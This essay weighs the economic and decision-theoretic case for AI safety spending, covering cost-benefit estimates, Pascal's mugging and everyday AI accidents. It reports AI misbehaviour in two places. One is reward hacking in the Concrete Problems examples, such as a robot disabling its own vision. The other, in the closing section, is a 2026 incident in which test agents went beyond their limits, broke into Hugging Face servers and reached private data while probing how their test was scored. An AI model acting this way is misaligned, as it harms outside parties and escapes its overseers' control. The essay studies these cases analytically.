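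If such a catastrophe happened, each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. The measures pass the test even without counting benefits to later generations or people in other countries.

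These assumptions about money and time are cautious, but the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, out of a large number of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They call this a low bar, and their best estimate is 0.5 points. A sceptic could reasonably answer that nobody has data on such worlds. If the true figure were 0.06 points, the benefits would be slightly smaller than the $400 billion cost.

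Their total also reveals little about AI in particular, because most of the money would be spent on pandemics. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is a much easier target than the one for Jones's national programme, mostly because the $10 billion programme is so much smaller.

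The pandemic measures are a good example of safety measures whose side benefits are enough to justify them. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to lower the chance by at least that much and to cost less than $32 billion a year. A government could therefore adopt them without believing that any pandemic will ever kill five billion people.

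### How well does the money work?

All of these calculations depend on how much risk a given amount of money removes, and there is very little evidence about this. Jones's guesses have also changed. In the paper, his quick estimate multiplied an elasticity of 0.01 by a risk of 1%. In his slides for a July 2025 meeting, he uses an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. The two changes cancel out, so he still gets 1.8% of GDP, which makes that figure look more secure than it is. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is that the spending works.

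In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari puts two question marks beside the elasticity and asks what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they hoped to prevent. Many proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how fast companies develop the technology, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to build less AI.

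The shape of Jones's risk curve is another guess, and it may make small programmes look less worthwhile than they are. He bases the whole curve on how much spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk. But the first billion dollars could go to the most promising projects, and might reduce the risk far more than the average billion in a $30 trillion programme. If so, a country could have good reason to fund the best projects even if it estimated the risk at well below 2.4%.

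In his August slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP. The United States has about 340 million people, whose lives are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each, so the spending would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 34,000 to be worth its cost. On Jones's baseline curve, it would lower it by only about one in 87,000, which is not enough. It would be enough if the first projects worked two and a half times as well as the curve implies, which seems quite possible, though nobody has shown it.

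### What is a life worth when everyone is at risk?

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small and separate dangers, such as whether to take a riskier job for higher pay. The economist Judith Chevalier doubts that it measures what societies will pay to avoid extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that Jones has to assume extinction is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Some might think extinction is worse because it also ends everything that people have built and passed on, while others might think it is less bad because nobody would be left to grieve.

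Chevalier looks instead at what the United States spends on defence against asteroids. A large asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects the whole world. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of a strike that would destroy the country by around 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for lives ten years from now. Using that value in his model would raise the break-even probability from 2.4% to about 24%.

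Chevalier's figure of $0.75 million per life is better evidence of what governments are likely to pay to save a life than of what they should pay. She describes her figures as rough, and low spending may only mean that voters find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so the government may be spending less than its citizens want. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

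Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a measure the best use of the money. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum post about Jones's paper, notes that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. To match them, a $100 billion programme would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point, even counting all eight billion people in the world. This is about 85 times the reduction that the American test requires. The comparison is a limited objection to the programme, because those charities could hardly spend another $100 billion at the same price per life. A government that already spends millions of dollars to save one life on the roads also can't easily apply the $5,000 standard to AI safety alone.

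### Can money buy safety on this scale?

Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* would be very concerned if a government spent $100 billion a year on reducing the risk from AI. Many people in the field already accuse one another of making things worse, and a sudden large increase in spending could leave everyone less safe than no spending at all. In Jones's equation this cannot happen, because more spending always lowers the risk. If a programme raised the risk, the first term of the cost-benefit rule would be negative, and a larger loss would be a stronger reason to reject the programme.

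Shortages of resources other than money can also limit what a safety budget achieves. In Gan's model, the scarce resource is computing power. The laboratory initially gives 50% of its computing power to making its systems more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Extra safety research has to take computing power from one of the other two uses, so customers get less service or progress slows down, a tradeoff that a budget in dollars doesn't show. Gan adds that learning that safety research also makes systems more capable would change which plans are feasible for a regulator.

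Countries may also leave the spending to each other. If the United States pays to make AI safer, everyone else benefits, so other governments have less reason to contribute. Chevalier warns that this problem could be worse than with asteroids. If one country accepts costly limits on its AI development, others may push ahead to gain an advantage, which could undo some of the reduction in risk. Agreements to share the cost would help. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but countries that shared the cost could each gain more than they spent.

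## Very small and poorly supported probabilities

The cost-benefit rule multiplies the reduction in a disaster's probability by the loss the disaster would cause, and it puts no limit on the size of that loss. If someone describes a bad enough disaster, the product can exceed the cost of any precaution, however improbable the disaster is. A laboratory might then have to spend its whole budget on preventing something that will almost certainly never happen. Some sceptics think the case for precautions against unfriendly AI works this way. They also object that nobody has measured the probability of unfriendly AI, so an estimate of it deserves less trust than a measured probability would.

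### Four risks

The sceptic in the 2014 exchange restated the complaint about tiny probabilities as a puzzle in which there are four risks, and preventing each one is worth a certain number of utils, or units of value.

| Probability | Value of prevention (utils) | Expected value (utils) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 20 | 2 |
| 1/100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁶ | 1,000,000 |

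The probability in the last row is a decimal point followed by 9,999 zeros and a 1. Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, and −10,000 + 10,006 = 6, so the expected value is 10⁶, or one million. The sceptic asked which risk the critic would prevent, all else equal.

The critic chose the last risk because it has the highest expected utility. The sceptic had an objection to either choice. Someone who picks the last risk should apparently also give money to any stranger who promises a big enough miracle. Someone who rejects it as too improbable needs a reason to stop there, because the same thinking might favour the 1-in-10 risk over the 1-in-1,000 risk, even though the latter is worth 500 times as much.

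The sceptic applied this to charities. If an AI charity is better than a deworming charity because of its expected value, then the miracle-worker is better than both. But if deworming is better because it is more likely to work, then some other cause that is even more likely to work is better than deworming. The sceptic therefore wanted a justified minimum for what counts as probable, but didn't have one to offer.

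The lack of an exact minimum is less damaging than the sceptic suggested. We can tell a toddler from a pensioner without being able to name the day on which a child becomes an adult. Likewise, a person can ignore the last risk and still prefer preventing the 1-in-1,000 risk to preventing the 1-in-10 one. But they should be able to explain what is different about the last risk, which is surprisingly hard to do.

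### Pascal's mugging

The stranger with the miracle comes from a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. It is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever a person gives up by believing in God. A common reply to his argument is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

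Eliezer Yudkowsky showed in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) that the problem remains when every number is finite. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is unimaginably larger.

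The threat is almost certainly a lie, but paying still has the higher expected value. One precise version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. An extra arrow adds very little to the description but multiplies the number of victims enormously, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no instinct to dismiss the stranger. One commenter suggested that the possibilities cancel out, because paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and that with numbers this large, even a slight difference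 is enough for the calculation to favor paying.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over if Pascal hands him his wallet. Pascal gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the contents, and a much lower chance that he would return 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and would deliver on any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The offer has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal can see no flaw in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

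The mugger's victim may have gone wrong by assigning the same probability to every possible promise. Earlier he had sensibly trusted the mugger less as the sums of money grew. If his credence always fell at least in proportion to the size of the promise, no promise could be worth more to him than a fixed amount. According to Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson noted in a 2007 comment that people were already discussing low prior probabilities for states in which many people get hurt. But lowering credence in proportion to the stakes can make someone disbelieve good evidence. A scientist who really could save billions of people would have to start by treating that as almost impossible, simply because billions is a large number.

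### Why every answer has a price

Philosophers have looked for a more general solution, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every solution has unwelcome consequences. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. The person dies that night after accepting 50,000 swaps, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of any reward.

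Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every swap in the series is worth making, since anyone who followed it would give up a sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. A theory is timid if it implies that the swaps should stop somewhere, because at that point no increase in the reward can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which few people want to do.

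#### Capping the value of outcomes

One timid approach is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, which economists call a bounded utility function. If Bostrom's Pascal thought that no reward could be worth more than 10 billion happy days, he would value the mugger's offer at no more than 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁶ days, or about a tenth of a second, and would keep his wallet.

The critic in the 2014 thread gave this answer too, saying that their utility function was probably bounded, so a mugger could take only a limited amount. This answer fits badly with the critic's choice among the four risks. An outcome can be worth 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁶ utils only if the bound is at least that high, and a bound that high gives hardly any protection from muggers.

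A low ceiling on value has odd consequences. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life comes very close to the ceiling, and a coin toss decides between that life on heads and a short period of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person with this ceiling would refuse to increase the happy years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so added one second of misery on tails. The ceiling can also make the value of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things happened long ago in other galaxies, the world may already be near its maximum value, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even harder to accept, because further years of suffering don't seem to matter less and less. This counts against using a limit to evaluate safety measures, whose purpose is to prevent harm.

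But some calculations about AI limit how much can be at stake. On the earlier figures, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Lowering the chance of losing them all by one in 10 quadrillion, the credence in Bostrom's story, is worth only 34 cents. A cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today, as most of Jones's figures do, therefore can't use absurdly small probabilities to justify expensive measures. The argument for AI safety becomes a Pascal's mugging only if it also counts an enormous number of future people.

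#### Ignoring small probabilities

Another timid approach, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. This is probably closest to what most people do. But the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose a laboratory ignores every risk below one in 1,000, and its engineers list 50 separate ways its AI could cause a disaster, each with a probability of one in 5,000. The laboratory would ignore all 50, although together they amount to a 1% chance of disaster.

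Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, where the combined probability is below the cutoff. The 50 disasters now count together, so the laboratory can't ignore them all. But the cutoff becomes absurdly important. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, if it is just below the cutoff, counts as no better than a chance of creating one good life that is just above it. A mugger can also get round the cutoff by making a claim just credible enough to exceed it.

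There is a reason to have a cutoff, even if nobody can say exactly where it belongs. Maximising expected value is attractive partly because gains and losses average out over many choices. For example, someone who faces 1,000 separate dangers, each with a one-in-1,000 probability, has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. The last of the sceptic's four risks is so improbable that gains and losses wouldn't average out over any number of choices a person could make. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues similarly that people live only once and needn't care about such chances. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, also claims that very small probabilities break an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, though it concedes that any definition of "small enough" is somewhat arbitrary.

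Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that Monton's argument has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because very many people make decisions that affect the world, and a policy that almost never does good when one person follows it may do good when the whole group does.

#### Accepting the conclusion

Hayden Wilkinson thinks we should accept the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism. This is the view that a chance of a large enough finite good is better than the certainty of any smaller one, however tiny the chance, as long as it is above zero. His main example is a donor with $2,000, who could either buy mosquito nets that are certain to save one life or fund research with a minute chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. If fanaticism is true, funding the research is better.

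Wilkinson knows that this sounds absurd, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that the alternatives are worse. If we reject fanaticism, our choice between two charities can depend on our uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect.

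Accepting fanaticism still has very troubling implications. The donor would almost certainly let someone die for nothing, and would have to choose the same way if the nets saved a billion people. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, so a sincere fanatic might spend every resource on the remotest hope of infinite happiness. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also applies the view to losses, so that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. A government that believed this could let an ordinary epidemic run its course to guard against a barely conceivable one.

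Some philosophers decline to choose between these positions. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism, and suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should leave some of these options unranked. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel treats decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when the values get huge. This is a sensible response to Pascal's mugger, but it is less helpful to an official who has to decide whether to use decision theory to assess a proposed safeguard.

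### Brittle evidence

The complaint about evidence doesn't depend on the probability being small. The sceptic in 2014 imagined two threats of extinction in 2040: an asteroid that astronomers have spotted, with a calculated chance of 0.001 of hitting the Earth, and unfriendly AI, with a supposed chance of 50%. The sceptic thought the AI figure could easily prove wrong because it comes purely from inference, whereas the asteroid figure comes from observation. The critic answered that this difference is irrelevant to calculating expected utility.

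The critic was right about the standard theory. Suppose one person thinks the chance of extinction from AI is either 10% or 90% and finds both equally plausible, which gives a credence of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Another person is certain that the chance is exactly 50%. The theory uses only the final credence, so for a choice they have to make today, the two should act alike, and both should consider the AI threat 500 times as serious as the asteroid.

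Many people don't choose this way. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls, one with an even mix and one with an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the even mix, whichever colour wins. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. A simple rule that produces it is to judge each option by the least favourable probability that seems reasonable.

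Ambiguity aversion can count in favour of AI precautions. The £2 million monitoring system from the earlier example prevents one in ten losses of £1 billion. If the chance of such a loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the worst case without monitoring is an expected loss of £200 million. With monitoring, it is £182 million including the cost of the system, so an ambiguity-averse firm that compares worst cases buys it. If the firm also thinks the system might prevent no losses, the worst case with monitoring rises to £202 million and the firm does not buy it. Poor evidence about the danger can therefore strengthen the case for a safeguard, while poor evidence about the safeguard weakens it. A drawback of comparing worst cases is that the decision depends on the most extreme estimate, which often has the least support.

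Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a method that suits the sceptic better. The sceptic had hoped that GiveWell would explain what was wrong with arguments from huge stakes, and Karnofsky had already tried in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. His idea is to combine an estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it, giving the estimate less weight the less reliable it is. Assume that the true net benefits of similar projects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of s, and that the estimate has a typical error of e. Then

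adjusted estimate = estimate × s² ÷ (s² + e²).

If s is 10, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 5, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.1. When the error grows along with the claim, a more extravagant claim ends up counting for less, which is what Bostrom's Pascal needed. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story along these lines in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

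Karnofsky's method is compatible with expected-value theory because it is a way of working out what to believe before multiplying anything. The sceptic could use it to argue that nobody should have accepted an inferred 50% as their final credence. But the amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the bell curve, under which enormous benefits are nearly impossible from the start. If a few projects are thousands of times better than the typical one, the formula shrinks the estimates for the best of them far too much. People also disagree about the starting figure for AI, which will be low if they compare it with earlier technologies that caused alarm and high if they compare it with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

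### Low confidence as a reason for caution

The critic concluded the opposite, that poor evidence calls for more caution. The sceptic agreed in the case of the particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth.

An example with invented figures shows why ignorance matters when a calculated risk is very small. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is one chance in 1,000 that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times what the physicists calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

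Low confidence in a reassuring argument is a reason for more caution, but the same kind of doubt also lowers a high estimate of risk. Suppose an argument gives a 50% chance of extinction from AI, but there is an even chance that the argument is mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 25%. Doubt about an alarming argument is therefore a reason for less caution, though seldom for none.

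The sceptic also made the practical objection that people can't guard against everything they are unsure about. The sceptic refused to spend anything on avoiding some exotic disease when likelier risks could be crippling, but saw an accelerator as different because somebody could already build it and there were good reasons for concern.

The critic's lesson resembles the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a well-known weak version about the environment, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to object to, and it conflicts with any version of the precondition claim that requires proof of the risk first. But it doesn't settle how much to spend, because a measure still has to be cost-effective.

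The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Its best-known defect, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has stressed, is that precautions carry risks too. If a regulator bans an AI system that reads medical scans until someone proves it harmless, patients avoid the system's mistakes but may die of tumours it would have found. Nobody has proved the ban harmless either, so the principle forbids both allowing the system and banning it. The regulator therefore has to compare the two risks, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

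### Does the objection apply to AI?

Some sceptics, including the one in the 2014 thread, think the case for AI safety is Pascal's mugging or something close to it. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge after people at a conference told him that reducing the risk from AI would be enormously important even if the chance of success were arbitrarily small. He objected that this reasoning requires knowing whether a donation has a 10⁻¹⁵ or a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of working, and that nobody can know this.

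The best-known advocates of precaution don't argue from tiny probabilities. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI* notes that this estimate includes disasters that people survive, and compares it with a 10% chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 2082. People wouldn't call a response to that asteroid a Pascal's mugging, because a 10% chance isn't tiny. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misuse the term by applying it whenever the stakes are high, whatever the probability.

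Yudkowsky, who named the problem, goes much further than Ord. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares answer no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* and say that they approve of society taking justified risks. But they deny that AI is a "tail risk". They compare it to a car heading for a cliff, where the passengers have better reasons to stop than a faulty seatbelt. Someone who accepts their estimate can justify precautions without appealing to vast numbers of future people. The sceptic can still say that their evidence is brittle, which is a better objection to them than Pascal's mugging.

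Sceptics who put the risk in the mugger's range are making a very confident claim. Someone who made one independent judgement every second, and was wrong one time in 10¹⁵, would make the first mistake after about 30 million years on average. Few people can be that sure about a technology that doesn't exist yet. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* similarly argues that Matthews gave reasons to be uncertain and then treated them as reasons to think success almost impossible. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century, a 10% chance that it would then be hostile, and a 1% chance that a large research programme would prevent the disaster. The chance that the programme prevents a disaster is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is small but far larger than 10⁻¹⁵.

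One commenter defended Matthews by arguing that nobody has evidence for any lower limit on the chance of success, so a donation might do almost nothing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related argument, pointing out that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. The comparison is a fair warning against acting on anything merely conceivable. But several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is known to be preparing an alien invasion, and this is some evidence of risk even if it doesn't settle the probability.

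Even if a disaster were quite likely, a $1,000 donation could have only a minute chance of preventing it. The response to Matthews quotes Rob Wiblin's comparison with volunteering in a US presidential campaign. A volunteer has between one chance in 100,000 and one in 10 million of changing the result, and people don't usually call volunteering irrational for that reason. Governments and AI companies can change the risk by much more than one donor can, so minute probabilities are less of a problem for them.

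The objection is strongest against people who argue as Matthews's acquaintances did. In Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. The stranger appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, without claiming any magic powers. A laboratory should ask for a better argument for a safety protocol if the one it has been given would justify the free pint equally well.

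## Safety measures that pay without a misaligned superintelligence

Many safety protocols can be justified without an argument about tiny probabilities. The most direct reply to the precondition claim is that AI systems far short of superintelligence already cause harm, and some protocols prevent it. Someone certain that nobody would ever build a superintelligence would still want a self-driving car to brake for pedestrians and a hospital to check an AI system's advice before its doctors relied on it.

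### Accidents without extreme scenarios

The reply is almost as old as the 2014 exchange. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful results that a system's designers neither expected nor intended. They noted that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without those scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise thought it essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

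Their running example is a robot that cleans an office, and each problem is a way for it to go wrong.

- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking. Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object it finds.
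- Unsafe exploration. It experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift. It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

A robot could do all of this while being less intelligent than a cat, and the problems would still be hard to fix. A designer could penalise the robot for changing the room, but if the penalty measures how far the room is from its starting state, the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. This is a small, harmless version of what people fear from unfriendly AI, a machine that resists human decisions because its objective was badly written.

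Dario Amodei, the first author, now runs Anthropic and called for a worldwide slowdown in 2026, so a person can defend safety work on ordinary grounds and also believe in the larger risk. Other researchers supported the ordinary case too. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so respondents could agree without holding any view about superintelligence. The rise since 2016 may partly reflect a difference in definitions.

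*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the problems listed in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real accidents. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, because the system couldn't distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but he relied too much on the automation, and US investigators found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention didn't work. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its algorithm failed to identify her, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their test drivers' behaviour but "rarely did so", and the investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture.

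These cases support safety protocols in general, but they count against protocols that are written down and not followed. Uber had a safeguard that might have saved a life, but nobody was using it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that real failures usually result from how people and organisations use a system, and less often from a technical malfunction alone.

Harm can also be less visible than a crash. A cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an IBM system to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it relied on published guidelines and studies, and it didn't adjust when a new drug changed how doctors treated some lung cancers. The project closed before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* describes translation software that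 confused smallpox with syphilis in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. A few days' testing by a nurse who speaks Tigrinya would probably catch such errors, and the case for paying for it doesn't depend on any risk from superintelligence.

### What "AI safety" means

Whether AI safety protocols are worthwhile only if unfriendly AI is a real risk depends partly on how "AI safety" is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three accounts of the field. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field mainly to research on catastrophes from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

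The precondition claim is close to true by definition under the Catastrophic Conception, because a safety protocol has nothing to prevent if no catastrophe is possible, but it is plainly false under the Safety Conception. Two people who use different conceptions could therefore disagree about the claim while agreeing about every actual safeguard.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception because it explains why such different projects belong to one field, and because they expect it to lead to less harm. The first reason bears on the claim that safety protocols are worthwhile only if unfriendly AI is a real risk, because it rests on how often one method reduces both ordinary and extreme harms. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material, so a developer who filters that data reduces both problems.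 They add that some feared catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that researchers already study.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second reason is weaker. They compare a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each would prevent with communities that consider only catastrophes or only engineering. The first community is almost certain to come out ahead, because they define it as always choosing the best projects. Real communities choose less well, and specialists sometimes make faster progress on a hard problem, just as a cancer hospital isn't worse for not treating broken legs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority wherever it deserved it, though they suspect that it often wouldn't deserve it.

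The definition of safety also affects budgets. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson complained, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, that big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Governments have sometimes used a broader definition. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a US executive order in which "safety" seems to cover everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. A definition that wide makes the precondition claim false, but it is little help to officials deciding what to fund.

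*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, selected from 2,783 candidates. The candidates came from a search of two academic databases on 1 November 2023 and from references in 11 influential works. The review sorts the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual cases in the data that cause a system to make mistakes. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour and includes the few papers on existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the papers were explicitly about extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a practical method for reducing some risk.

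These proportions probably understate how much attention the extreme risk gets. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of work on classifying messy data, and the review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of unfriendly AI takes place. The review also ended before the agents of 2026 existed. But the number of papers on extinction matters little here, because the review found hundreds of papers about other uses of safety work, and those count against the precondition claim.

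### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was internally testing the agents' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses, and had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that most of the activity came from an internal research model with reduced safeguards, and that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

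The agents do not seem to have been trying to hurt anyone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent was mapping out what it could do, with some caution. Hugging Face's investigators believe it was looking for the answers to the test. METR, which examined the agents' messages, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Either explanation makes this a case of reward hacking, like the robot that switches off its vision, although the agents' shortcut involved another company's computers.

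The attack was unusually large. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* puts the number of actions investigators recovered at about 17,600 over five days. As many as 700 agents took part, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by Hugging Face founder Thomas Wolf.

Hugging Face suffered the best-documented harm. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of its servers and reached some private data and internal credentials. The company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to tests of this kind, and Wolf said they stole nothing critical. Most of the harm was probably the time security staff at several firms spent investigating the incident and repairing the damage. OpenAI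 (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the damage, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to assess the models' behaviour.

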